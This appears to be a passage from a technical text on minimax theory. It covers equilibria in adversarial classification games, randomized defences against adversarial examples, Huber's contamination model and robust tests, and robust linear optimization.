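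Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, found all the equilibria of a related game. Their attacker keeps the reward from an attack even when caught, but incurs a penalty for being detected. The defender also suffers a loss from false alarms. This loss depends only on the defender's choice of classifier, so adding it to the attacker's payoff does not change which attack is best, and the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one. They found that the defender must randomize, and only over classifiers that raise the alarm when an attack's reward exceeds some threshold.

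The spam games have finitely many messages, but images and their perturbations vary continuously. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues proved in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) that no deterministic equilibrium exists in this continuous setting. They assume two classes, classifiers that take the sign of a continuous function, and an attacker who moves inputs by at most $\varepsilon$ and incurs a penalty. The penalty is proportional either to the share of inputs moved or to the average distance.

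The proof follows each side's best reply to the other. A penalized attacker moves only the inputs close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. The area just inside the "yes" region then contains only "no" inputs that have crossed over. The defender's best reply is to answer "no" there, and the old attack is then no longer the attacker's best reply.

The theorem of Pinot and colleagues rules out a fixed classifier that remains the best reply to the best attack on it. They conclude from this that no deterministic defence can withstand every attack, which is more than the theorem establishes. Model B in the earlier example had the smallest worst-case loss, and that guarantee held even though the model was not part of any equilibrium.

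They also proved that randomizing helps against the penalized attacker. For any classifier, consider a second classifier that is the best reply to the best attack on the first. A mixture of the two, with enough weight on the original, has a strictly lower worst-case risk than the original alone.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues dropped the penalty and let both sides randomize in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021). The learner chooses a probability distribution over model parameters, and the attacker may move each input at random within distance $\varepsilon$. The min-max and max-min values are equal if the loss is bounded and takes the higher value wherever it jumps. The 0–1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, meets these conditions for a classifier with a continuous score if a score of exactly zero counts as an error.

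Their assumptions serve the same purpose as those in Sion's theorem. Each player's set of distributions is convex, and the attacker's is also compact, so a worst distribution always exists. The learner's set need not be compact, because a network's weights can grow without limit, so there may be no best distribution over classifiers, only a sequence of distributions whose values approach the optimum.

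Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, removed the restriction on the classifier instead. They consider two classes, the 0–1 loss and a classifier that may answer "yes" on any measurable region of ordinary Euclidean space. They proved, with a tool from robust statistics, that this game has an equilibrium with a deterministic classifier. For equally common classes, its error is

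$$\tfrac12\left(1 - D_\varepsilon\right)$$

$D_\varepsilon$ is the smallest possible share of pairs more than $2\varepsilon$ apart when each input of one class is paired with an input of the other. If a pair is at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, the attacker can move both inputs to their midpoint, where any classifier gets one of them wrong.

For example, suppose half of the "no" inputs lie at −3 and half at −1, half of the "yes" inputs lie at 1 and half at 3, and $\varepsilon = 1.5$. Only the inputs at −1 and 1 can form close pairs, so $D_\varepsilon = 1/2$ and the smallest worst-case error is 1/4. A classifier that answers "yes" above −1 achieves this error, because perturbations can make it misclassify only the "no" inputs at −1.

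In this equilibrium the attacker may still have to move inputs from the same location to different places. For example, if all the "no" inputs lie at 0, half the "yes" inputs lie at −2 and half at 2, and $\varepsilon=1$, the attacker can make the classes indistinguishable only by moving half of the "no" inputs to −1 and half to 1.

Pydi and Jog also had to make sure that the error under attack is well defined. This error is the probability of the set of inputs from which the attacker can reach a wrong answer. For some regions that are measurable in the standard (Borel) sense, that set is not Borel measurable. Using the wider family of Lebesgue measurable sets solves the problem in Euclidean space. The problem never arises for the open and closed regions that a continuous score produces.

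Later existence and minimax theorems cover the smoother surrogate losses that replace the 0–1 loss in training. Frank and Niles-Weed proved such theorems in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022). Finding the best score for each input separately works only without an attacker, because an attacker makes the score at one point affect the loss of every input within $\varepsilon$. The best score may also be infinite, for instance where every input has the same label and the loss keeps falling as the score grows.

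*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) uses their theorem to obtain the same equality for the 0–1 loss. The proof uses a surrogate loss that is never below the 0–1 loss but has the same max-min value at the worst-case distributions. The 0–1 risk of the score that minimizes the surrogate risk therefore lies between this shared value and the surrogate's min-max value. The minimax theorem makes these two values equal, so the 0–1 risk equals them too.

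### Why the results do not conflict

Pinot and colleagues find no deterministic equilibrium, while Pydi and Jog find one, because only Pinot and colleagues penalize the attacker for moving inputs. Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that without the penalty their game can have an equilibrium, which they call trivial. In their illustration, each class follows a bell curve. If the curves are centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the attacker shifts both classes 0.5 towards the middle. The best boundary stays at 0, and the error rises from 2.3% to 6.7%.

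In the game with inputs at −1 and +1, even a tiny penalty for moving inputs destroys the saddle point. Against a constant classifier, the attacker gains nothing by moving inputs, so it leaves them in place to avoid the penalty. The defender's best response is then a classifier that separates −1 from +1. When $\varepsilon=1.5$, no such classifier can protect both classes, so the attacker starts moving inputs again and the defender relabels the points where they land. One side can always do better by changing its strategy.

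Pinot and colleagues defend the penalty as realistic, since an attacker has little reason to tamper with an image when doing so makes no difference. The worst-case training objective has no such penalty, so Pydi and Jog's result matches that objective more closely. Their result also limits how much randomizing can help against an attacker who faces no penalty. At the worst-case distributions, every fixed classifier errs at least as often as the optimal one. A randomized classifier's error rate is an average of fixed classifiers' error rates, so it cannot be lower than the optimal classifier's.

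Randomizing can still help when the choice of classifiers is limited, as an example from Meunier and colleagues shows. Half of the data are "no" inputs at 0, the other half are "yes" inputs split equally between −1 and 1, and $\varepsilon=1$. One classifier answers "yes" below −1/2 and the other answers "yes" above 1/2. Each has a worst-case error of 1. Choosing between them by a coin toss lowers the worst-case error to 3/4, because the attacker can move each "no" input in only one direction, which fools only one of the classifiers on that input.

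But a classifier that always answers "yes" has a worst-case error of only 1/2. Once that classifier is allowed, randomizing can't lower the error further, because the attacker can move every input to 0. The coin toss helped here only because the two original classifiers were so poor.

### A single network with a fixed architecture

Adversarial training produces a single set of parameters for a network with a fixed architecture, whereas the theorem of Meunier and colleagues uses a distribution over parameters, and Pydi and Jog allow regions that such a network cannot represent. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) prove in *Adversarial Example Games* that the order of play does not matter if the loss is convex, the attacker can use any measurable strategy within the budget, and the set of classifiers is convex. They point out that the set of networks with a fixed architecture is not convex.

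The functions that a network of fixed size can compute need not form a convex set. For example, a network with one hidden unit computes $v\max(0,ux)$, where $u$ and $v$ are its weights. It can represent both $\max(0,x)$ and $-\max(0,-x)$, but not their average, $x/2$, because every function it can compute is flat on at least one side of zero. Bose and colleagues argue that large networks are good candidates for approximating the equilibrium, since they can approximate almost any function and the set of functions they can compute is nearly convex, but this is not a proof for any particular architecture.

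Linear classifiers do form a convex set. For logistic regression under the max norm, Bose and colleagues find a deterministic saddle point if none of the optimal weights is zero. At this point, the classifier uses the weights that minimize the worst-case formula given earlier for this model, and the adversary uses the worst-case perturbation against those weights.

Even where a saddle point exists, gradient steps may not reach it. The loss $xy$, with $x$ and $y$ between −1 and 1, satisfies all of Sion's hypotheses and has a saddle point at $(0,0)$. If both players take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1, their squared distance from the saddle point grows by 1% at every step. Starting 0.1 away, they are 0.16 away after 100 steps. Adversarial training usually takes several attack steps for each update of the network, so it need not behave like this, but none of the minimax theorems guarantees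 that it converges. Bose and colleagues called convergence for games between neural networks an open question.

Other methods aim for a distribution over networks. Meunier and colleagues propose algorithms for finite mixtures, and *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) adds a regularization term to the game for the same purpose.

### Randomized defences in practice

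Pinot and colleagues based a defence called boosted adversarial training on their theorem. They trained one network adversarially, trained a second on adversarial examples made against the first, and used the second for a random 20% of inputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the mixture was 55% accurate under a max-norm attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 80% compared with 83%.

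The attack was projected gradient descent, a local search that repeatedly steps towards higher loss and returns to the norm ball whenever it leaves. It used the average loss of the two networks to account for the random choice between them. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that this is a mistake, because the perturbation that most raises the average loss may fool neither network.

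Evaluating a randomized classifier by maximizing its average loss can overstate its robustness. Suppose two classifiers have scores $0.9+\delta_1$ and $0.9+\delta_2$, where a positive score is correct, and the attacker has a Euclidean budget of 1. The perturbation $(-1,0)$ fools the first classifier, so choosing between them by coin toss has a worst-case accuracy of at most 50%. But the average logistic loss is highest at about $(-0.71,-0.71)$, where both scores are 0.19. Both classifiers are still correct there, so an evaluation based on the average loss would give 100% accuracy.

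Dbouk and Shanbhag therefore built an attack that goes through the classifiers one at a time. It adjusts the perturbation to fool each in turn and keeps the change only if the mixture's accuracy does not rise. On CIFAR-10, with a small network (ResNet-20) and max-norm perturbations, the mixture's accuracy fell from 61.1% under the old attack to 40.7% under the new one, compared with 45.7% for adversarial training alone. The mixture did worse than the single network in all 16 combinations of architecture, dataset and norm that they report. When they varied the odds for the ResNet-20 mixture, it did best when it always used the adversarially trained network.

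We can tell when two classifiers are worth mixing by counting inputs. Let $d$ be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier, but not both with the same perturbation. Mixing helps on these inputs but hurts on those where only the worse classifier can be fooled. For any mixture that uses the better classifier more often than the other, the mixture beats the better classifier alone exactly when $d$ is larger than the difference between the two classifiers' worst-case errors.

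Boosted adversarial training does not protect the second network from attacks on itself. If it fails on nearly every input under attack, as ordinary networks do, and the first fails on 54%, then $d$ has to exceed 46%. On about five-sixths of the inputs where the first network fails, there would have to be no perturbation that fools both. Dbouk and Shanbhag's *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives general conditions for randomized ensembles to be useful and introduces a new way to train them.

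Defences that add random noise to each input have a better record. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that one of them, randomized smoothing, comes with a proof of robustness in the Euclidean norm. Even these defences may not need randomness at test time. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows that one can draw a fixed set of noise samples in advance and obtain a deterministic classifier whose loss under attack is close to that of the randomized original, so the defender no longer has to keep the random draws secret. The number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options open to the attacker.

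## Huber's contamination model and minimax estimation

Wald's rule protects against every distribution in a set but does not specify the set. In 1964, Peter Huber chose the set of distributions that are almost normal. John Tukey had shown four years earlier that standard statistical methods can perform much worse on almost normal data than on exactly normal data.

### Why the sample mean is fragile

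If measurement errors are exactly normal, no unbiased estimator of the true value has lower variance than the sample mean. Tukey mixed errors of standard deviation 1 with a small fraction of errors of standard deviation 3. Errors from the wider distribution are hard to spot because about two-thirds of them lie within 3 units of zero, as do almost all the others. If they make up 10% of the data, the variance of a single error rises from 1 to 1.8. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, puts the efficiency of the mean at about 70% in this case, so the best estimator would need only 70% as many observations for the same precision.

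Measures of spread are even more fragile. In 1920, Ronald Fisher defended the standard deviation against the mean absolute deviation, which is only 88% as efficient for exactly normal data. In Tukey's mixture, 0.18% contamination is enough to make the mean absolute deviation more efficient. Hampel collected reports on real data and concluded that 5–10% of values are typically wrong.

Deleting the outliers and then taking the mean does not always work. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, points out that several outliers can mask one another, and that outliers are hard to recognize without already having a fairly robust estimate.

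### The contamination model and M-estimators

Huber assumed that the errors have the distribution

$$F = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi + \varepsilon H$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution, $\varepsilon$ is a known fraction and $H$ is unknown. Each observation is good with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise can be anything.

Huber looked for the best estimator among what he called M-estimators, which minimize a sum $\sum_i \rho(x_i - T)$ over $T$. The mean uses $\rho(t)=t^2/2$ and the median uses $\rho(t)=|t|$. If $\psi$ is the derivative of $\rho$, the estimate solves $\sum_i \psi(x_i-T)=0$, so $\psi$ measures how strongly each observation influences the estimate. This influence grows in proportion to the observation's distance from the estimate for the mean, but is equally strong at every distance for the median.

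Huber's own estimator is a compromise, with $\psi(t)=t$ up to a distance $k$ from zero and $\psi(t)=\pm k$ beyond it. In the first section's example, the readings were 9, 10, 10, 11 and a faulty 1000, with a mean of 208. With $k=1.398$, the faulty reading contributes only 1.398 to the sum, so $T$ solves $40 - 4T + 1.398 = 0$ and the estimate is 10.35. The estimate would be the same if the faulty reading were 12.

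### The minimax theorem

Huber set up a game in which the statistician chooses $\psi$, Nature chooses $H$, and the statistician's loss is the large-sample variance of the estimate, multiplied by the number of observations:

$$V(\psi,F)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_F[\psi^2]}{\left(\mathbb{E}_F[\psi']\right)^2}$$

The numerator measures how much the pulls vary, and the denominator measures how quickly the total pull changes as $T$ moves. The faster it changes, the more precise the estimate. Huber allowed only symmetric $H$, so that the estimate has no bias. He used the large-sample variance because there is always some chance that every observation in a finite sample is bad, so the exact variance has no useful worst case.

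Suppose first that Nature has committed to an $F$ with density $f$. Let $s=-f'/f$, which is the steepness of the log density. Integration by parts gives $\mathbb{E}[\psi']=\mathbb{E}[\psi s]$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\left(\mathbb{E}[\psi']\right)^2 \le \mathbb{E}[\psi^2]\,I(F), \qquad\text{so}\qquad V(\psi,F)\ge \frac{1}{I(F)}$$

where $I(F)=\mathbb{E}[s^2]$ is the Fisher information, a measure of how much each observation reveals about the true value. Equality holds for $\psi=s$, which is the maximum likelihood estimator for $F$. Nature should therefore choose the distribution with the least Fisher information.

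For the normal distribution, $s(x)=x$, so the steepness grows without limit in the tails. Nature can only add probability to $(1-\varepsilon)\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The best it can do is to fill in the tails until the steepness never exceeds some $k$:

$$f_0(x)=\begin{cases}(1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(x) & |x|\le k\\ (1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(k)\,e^{-k(|x|-k)} & |x|>k\end{cases}$$

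This density is normal in the centre and exponential in the tails. It has to integrate to 1, which determines $k$:

$$\frac{2\varphi(k)}{k}-2\Phi(-k)=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

The negative derivative of $\log f_0$ is $x$ clipped to $[-k, k]$. This is Huber's $\psi$, so his estimator is the statistician's best reply to $f_0$.

It remains to show that $f_0$ is Nature's best reply to the estimator. Contamination raises the numerator of $V$ most when it lies beyond $k$, where $\psi^2=k^2$. It also adds nothing to the denominator there, because $\psi$ is flat. All the contamination in $f_0$ lies beyond $k$, so no other symmetric $H$ does more damage. The pair is therefore a saddle point, with the value

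$$\frac{1}{I(F_0)}=\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)\left(1-2\Phi(-k)\right)}$$

For $\varepsilon=0.05$, the right-hand side of the equation for $k$ is 0.0526, which gives $k\approx1.398$. The guaranteed variance is $1/(0.95\times0.838)\approx1.256$. The table compares the three estimators, again with variances multiplied by the number of observations.

| Estimator | Exactly normal data | 5% of errors with standard deviation 3 | Worst symmetric contamination of 5% |
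| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.40 | no limit |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Huber, $k=1.398$ | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.26 |

Huber's estimator has only 5% more variance than the mean when the data are clean. Minimax rules often lose much more accuracy than this, as in the inspector's estimate of faulty parts.

The least favourable distribution has much lighter tails than Huber had expected, because a statistician who knew that the bad values were enormous could simply discard them. Bad values do more damage where good observations might also lie.

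### Influence functions and the breakdown point

Frank Hampel approached robustness from the other end in his doctoral thesis, completed in the late 1960s. He asked how much a tiny amount of contamination at a single point $x$ changes the estimate. If $T(F)$ is the value that the estimator approaches with unlimited data from $F$, its influence function is

$$IF(x)=\lim_{t\to0}\frac{T\left((1-t)F+t\Delta_x\right)-T(F)}{t}$$

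where $\Delta_x$ puts all its probability on $x$. At the normal distribution, the mean has $IF(x)=x$, which is unbounded. The influence function of the median never exceeds 1.25 in absolute value, and that of Huber's estimator with $k=1.398$ never exceeds 1.67. This maximum is called the gross-error sensitivity, $\gamma$.

Hampel then minimized the variance for exactly normal data, subject to a limit on $\gamma$. The solutions are Huber's estimators again, with a different $k$ for each limit. The course notes *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel’s Problem)* explain the coincidence by proving that, for any nondecreasing $\psi$, the highest variance under contamination is

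$$\frac{V(\psi,\Phi)}{1-\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon\,\gamma^2}{(1-\varepsilon)^2}$$

Huber's criterion is Hampel's variance plus a penalty on sensitivity. For $k=1.398$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, these two terms are 1.10 and 0.15. The notes call Hampel's problem deeply meaningful and Huber's "just a nice mathematical elaboration". That seems harsh, since Huber's version gives a guarantee for a stated amount of contamination, while Hampel's requires the user to choose a limit on $\gamma$ without a stated amount to guide the choice.

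The influence function describes the effect of very small contamination. For large contamination, Hampel introduced the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad data that can push the estimate arbitrarily far. It is 0 for the mean and 1/2 for the median. It is also 1/2 for Huber's estimator when the spread of the good data is known, because each observation's pull is capped at $k$ and a minority can't outweigh a majority. The breakdown point does not measure precision, however. In *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, Huber (2002) called uncritical insistence on a breakdown point near 50% just as foolish as uncritical use of a procedure with one below 5%.

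The influence function also shows a weakness of Huber's estimator: an absurd value keeps its full pull of $k$ however far out it lies. Hampel proposed functions $\psi$ that fall smoothly back to zero, so that very distant values have no effect. He tried various estimators on a well-known set of ten differences in sleep between two drugs, nine of them between 0 and 2.4 hours and the tenth 4.6. The mean is 1.58. Robust estimators that never reject a value give 1.30 to 1.40, and those that do reject give 1.24 to 1.29, so the choice among robust methods changes the estimate less here than the choice to use one.

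### One-sided errors

The most serious restriction in Huber's theorem is the assumption that $H$ is symmetric. Real gross errors often fall mostly on one side, for instance when an instrument sticks at its upper limit. Such errors bias the estimate, and more data does not reduce the bias. If 5% of the data are bad and all lie far to the right, Huber's estimate is off by about 0.088 standard deviations, which exceeds the standard error once there are more than about 160 observations.

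Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, show how contamination affects confidence intervals. They drew 10,000 samples with all the bad values at 4 and computed the usual 95% intervals around Huber's estimate. With 5% contamination, the intervals contained the true value 92% of the time for samples of 20 but 82% for samples of 200, because larger samples narrowed the intervals without removing the estimate's bias. With 10% contamination, the figure for samples of 200 was 39%.

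Huber also showed in 1964 that the median has the smallest worst-case bias of any estimator that shifts along with the data. That bias $b$ satisfies $(1-\varepsilon)\Phi(b)=1/2$, which gives 0.066 for $\varepsilon=0.05$. Fraiman and colleagues combined the two criteria by minimizing the length of an interval that keeps its stated coverage under any contamination, symmetric or not. The best estimators are almost identical to Huber's, but their clipping point $k$ depends on the sample size. For 5% contamination and 95% intervals, $k$ is 1.158 for 20 observations and 0.552 for 500. The estimator moves towards the median as the sample grows because bias becomes the main problem.

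### Many dimensions

Huber's theorem estimates one number. In regression with many unknown coefficients, its guarantee weakens or disappears. Donoho and Montanari (2015), in *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators*, considered $m$ observations per coefficient, with both numbers growing together and normally distributed predictors. The best worst-case variance that Huber's estimators can achieve is then

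$$\frac{1}{I(F_0)-1/m}$$

and it has no finite limit if $I(F_0)\le 1/m$. For 5% contamination, $I(F_0)=0.796$, so ten observations per coefficient give a variance of 1.44 and two give 3.38. With two per coefficient, the guarantee fails completely at a contamination of 19.2%. In the one-dimensional problem, it never fails for any $\varepsilon$ below 1.

When estimating the centre of a cloud of points in $d$ dimensions, taking the median of each coordinate lets the errors add up. With 5% of the points far out along the main diagonal, each coordinate is off by 0.066, so in 10,000 dimensions the estimate is off by 6.6. Tukey proposed a better median, the point that maximizes the smallest number of data points in any half-space containing it. Loh gives its error as of order $\varepsilon+\sqrt{d/n}$ for $n$ observations, so the part due to contamination does not grow with the dimension. But computing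 it takes on the order of $n^{d-1}$ steps, which is impractical beyond a few dimensions.

Later algorithms avoid this by measuring variances. If the good data have variance 1 in every direction, placing 5% of points 10 units away in one direction shifts the mean by 0.5 and raises the variance in that direction to more than 5. Contamination that shifts the mean substantially therefore also produces excess variance. The filtering algorithm of Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variance and flags the outlying points along it. Given on the order of $d\log d$ observations, its error is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ in any dimension $d$. This holds even against an adversary stronger than Huber's, who inspects the whole sample before replacing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it.

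There is evidence that fast methods have limits here. *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2025) proves lower bounds on tests that compare a polynomial of the data with a threshold, for a version of robust mean estimation under Huber's model. The hard cases hide the contamination in one direction and match many moments of a normal distribution there, so simple polynomials do not detect it. The result does not rule out other fast algorithms.

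### Robust tests

Huber turned from estimation to testing in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (1965). To decide whether data come from $P_0$ or $P_1$, the classical test multiplies the likelihood ratios $p_1(x_i)/p_0(x_i)$ of all observations and compares the product with a threshold. Huber noted that a single ratio near zero or infinity can decide the outcome, so he replaced any ratio below $c'$ with $c'$ and any ratio above $c''$ with $c''$.

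For example, let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be normal distributions with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1. The likelihood ratio is $e^{2x}$. Nine readings of 1 favour $P_1$ by a factor of $e^{18}$, or about 66 million, but a tenth reading of −10 multiplies this by $e^{-20}$, so the product favours $P_0$. For 5% contamination, the clipping points are 1/6.65 and 6.65. The tenth reading then cancels only one of the others, and the data favour $P_1$ by nearly 4 million to one.

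The clipped test is the ordinary likelihood ratio test between two particular contaminated distributions, the least favourable pair. The contaminated version of $P_0$ puts all its bad observations where the ratio is at least $c''$. For any threshold below $c''$, no other contamination makes a high ratio more likely. Since the same distribution is worst at every threshold, it is also worst for a product of any number of independent ratios.

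Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, point out that Huber gave no way to set the thresholds for a chosen rate of false alarms. They rescale the clipped ratios so that the expected product is at most 1 under any contaminated $P_0$. The chance that the product ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so an analyst who rejects $P_0$ only when it does can stop at any time and keep the false alarm rate within 5%. Their method also covers hypotheses that contain many distributions, and contamination that depends on earlier observations.

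### Capacities and least favourable pairs

A general set of distributions need not contain one member that is worst at every threshold. Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, found a condition that guarantees it. Let $w(A)$ be the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives to the event $A$. The condition is that for all events $A$ and $B$,

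$$w(A\cup B)+w(A\cap B)\le w(A)+w(B)$$

A function with this property, plus some technical ones, is a 2-alternating capacity. Suppose a cheat controls 10% of the throws of a fair die. The cheat can raise the probability of either a 1 or a 2 to $0.9/6+0.1=0.25$, but can raise the probability of "1 or 2" only to 0.4, less than the sum of 0.5, because a single throw cannot land on both. For nested events, such as "1" and "1 or 2", the cheat can reach both maxima at once by always choosing 1. The events in which a likelihood ratio exceeds higher and higher thresholds are also nested, which is why a single distribution can be worst for all of them.

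Huber and Strassen proved that if both hypotheses have 2-alternating capacities, the minimax test is an ordinary likelihood ratio test between a fixed pair of distributions. Their proof required a form of compactness that Huber's contamination model lacks on the whole real line. Buja (1986), in *On the Huber-Strassen Theorem*, closed this gap by changing the topology of the space without changing the probabilities. Bednarski (1982) proved a converse, that if least informative pairs exist, the capacity is 2-alternating.

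### What robust testing costs in data

Least favourable pairs turn a robust test into an ordinary one, but the formulas don't show directly how much data it needs. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, measure the cost as the number of observations that brings the two worst-case error probabilities to a sum of at most 1/10. Up to a constant factor, it is

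$$\frac{1}{\sum_x\left(\sqrt{p^*(x)}-\sqrt{q^*(x)}\right)^2}$$

where $p^*$ and $q^*$ are the least favourable pair.

They proved that this number can jump when $\varepsilon$ barely changes. Suppose, for example, that a healthy machine never shows a certain fault code and a faulty machine shows it in 1% of readings. Contamination can add false codes to the healthy machine's readings and make real ones rarer in the faulty machine's. The formula gives about 100 readings for clean data, 1,200 for 0.5% contamination and 45,000 for 0.9%. Just above 0.99%, the two sets of distributions overlap and no amount of data is enough to tell the machines apart.

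Underestimating $\varepsilon$ can be worse than collecting too much data. In this example, a test designed for 0.5% contamination classifies the machine as faulty if the code appears in more than about 0.72% of readings. If the true contamination is 0.8%, a healthy machine can exceed that rate, and more data then makes a false alarm more likely. Vallinayagam and colleagues show that a test can fail in this way even when the underestimate is a vanishingly small fraction of $\varepsilon$.

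The type of contamination matters less than its amount. In Huber's model, an adversary can only add bad observations. A stronger model allows any distribution within total variation distance $\varepsilon$, so up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability can move anywhere. Vallinayagam and colleagues proved that the stronger model requires at most a constant factor more data than Huber's model with contamination $2\varepsilon$. Letting the adversary see the whole sample first has a smaller effect, equivalent to an arbitrarily small percentage increase in $\varepsilon$, again up to a constant factor. They also derived the least favourable pair for an adversary who can only delete observations, a case that had lacked explicit formulas for 60 years.

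## Uncertainty sets and robust counterparts

While Huber's model protects an estimate against bad observations, robust optimization protects a plan against errors in the numbers that define the planning problem, such as the yield of a chemical process or next year's demand. Its basic setting is linear programming, in which a planner minimizes a linear cost subject to linear constraints. Software can find the exact optimum of such a problem with thousands of variables, but the solution is guaranteed to be optimal only for the data the planner entered.

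### How small errors ruin an optimal plan

NETLIB is a public library of linear programs, and one of them, PILOT4, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in *Robust Optimization*, examine one constraint, which requires a certain sum to be at least 23.4. Most of its coefficients are numbers like −8.598819, which probably come from measurements or forecasts and are unlikely to be right beyond three or four digits. At the optimal solution, a term with the exact coefficient 1 contributes 104,958 and the uncertain terms contribute −104,935, which leaves just the required 23.4. Errors of 0.1% in the uncertain coefficients can shift the sum by 105, so it can fall short by about 450% of the required value. (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, print the same 450% for errors of 0.01%, but errors that small can cause a shortfall of at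 most 45% here.)

The worst case requires all the errors to shift the constraint in the same direction. When Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski drew the errors at random instead, the constraint still failed half the time, and the average shortfall in those failures was about 125%.

Other linear programs are also sensitive to small data errors, as PILOT4 is. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) studied 90 NETLIB problems. They treated simple fractions and the coefficients of equality constraints as exact and changed the other coefficients at random by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, the optimal solution then violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. The worst violation, in another constraint of PILOT4, was 210,000%.

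An optimal solution can fail even when the data are perfect, because it may be impossible to implement exactly. In an example from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's 2002 survey, an engineer combines 40 ring-shaped antennas and chooses a weight for each. The combined response must lie between 0.9 and 1 at angles of 77° to 90° above the plane of the rings. The engineer wants to minimize the sidelobe level, which is the largest response below 70°. The optimal weights achieve a level of 0.018. Nobody can set an amplifier exactly, so Ben-Tal and Nemirovski changed each weight at random by up to 0.1%. In 100 simulations, the sidelobe level ranged from 97 to 536.

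Such a collapse is possible only if the optimal weights are enormous and nearly cancel. A ring contributes at most π times its weight, so at a level of 536 the absolute weights must add up to more than 170,000. The problem as stated did not model errors, so nothing in it penalized such weights.

### The robust counterpart

A 1% error in a weight has the same effect as a 1% error in every coefficient that multiplies it. One theory can therefore cover both bad data and imprecise execution. Let $x$ be the plan, $c$ the costs and $a_i\cdot x\le b_i$ the constraints. The planner chooses an uncertainty set $U_i$ of possible values for the data of each constraint and solves the robust counterpart:

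$$\min_x \; c\cdot x \quad\text{subject to}\quad a_i\cdot x\le b_i \;\text{ for every } (a_i,b_i)\in U_i \text{ and every } i$$

If the costs are uncertain too, the planner minimizes a new variable $t$ and adds the constraint $c\cdot x\le t$ for every possible $c$. The plan is then guaranteed to cost at most $t$.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization*, list three assumptions behind this definition. The planner must fix every decision before learning the true data, cannot tolerate even a small constraint violation, and is responsible for the result only if the data fall within the set. The first assumption is often too strict. For example, a shop can place its June order after seeing May's sales, so a plan that fixes the order in advance is needlessly cautious. Letting later decisions depend freely on the data usually makes the problem intractable, so a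 common compromise is to restrict them to linear functions of the data plus a constant.

A planner who must commit before knowing the data can do much worse than one who commits afterwards. In an example adapted from Stanford CME 307's *Lecture 18* (2025), two depots hold one tonne of fuel between them, in unknown proportions, and a planner wants to ship as much as possible. A planner who knew the split could always ship the whole tonne, but the robust plan ships nothing because either depot might be empty. This is again the gap between min-max and max-min values, with the planner moving first. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, proved that the gap disappears if the data of each constraint vary independently of the others, the uncertain data enter linearly, and the plan must lie in a bounded convex set. The depot example violates the independence condition because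 the two amounts must add up to one tonne.

Soyster's 1973 proposal covered only a special case of the robust counterpart. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski laid out the general theory in their 1998 paper. While writing it, they learned that El Ghaoui and colleagues were developing the same approach for least-squares problems and constraints on matrices.

### From infinitely many constraints to a few

An uncertainty set usually has infinitely many members, so the robust counterpart has infinitely many constraints, which a computer cannot check one at a time. Duality solves this problem for linear constraints. An example is the single constraint $a\cdot x\le b$ with $a=\bar a+\delta$, where $\bar a$ is the planner's best guess and the error $\delta$ can be any vector satisfying the linear inequalities $D\delta\le d$.

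The constraint holds for every error exactly when it holds for the worst one:

$$\bar a\cdot x+\max_{D\delta\le d}\;\delta\cdot x\;\le\; b$$

The next step replaces the maximum with its dual. Choose any multipliers $y\ge0$, one for each inequality, with $D^{T}y=x$. Then $\delta\cdot x=(D\delta)\cdot y\le d\cdot y$ for every allowed error, so $d\cdot y$ is a ceiling on the damage. Strong duality for linear programs guarantees that the lowest such ceiling equals the worst case, provided that the set is bounded and not empty:

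$$\bar a\cdot x+\min_{y\ge0,\;D^{T}y=x}\;d\cdot y\;\le\; b$$

Now the inner minimization can be dropped. The smallest ceiling is low enough exactly when some ceiling is low enough, so it suffices to find one suitable $y$. The outer problem, which is already a minimization, can search for $y$ and $x$ together:

$$\bar a\cdot x+d\cdot y\le b,\qquad D^{T}y=x,\qquad y\ge 0$$

These are finitely many linear constraints, so the robust counterpart is again a linear program. The same shortcut would fail for the original maximum, because finding one error that doesn't violate the constraint does not show that the other errors don't.

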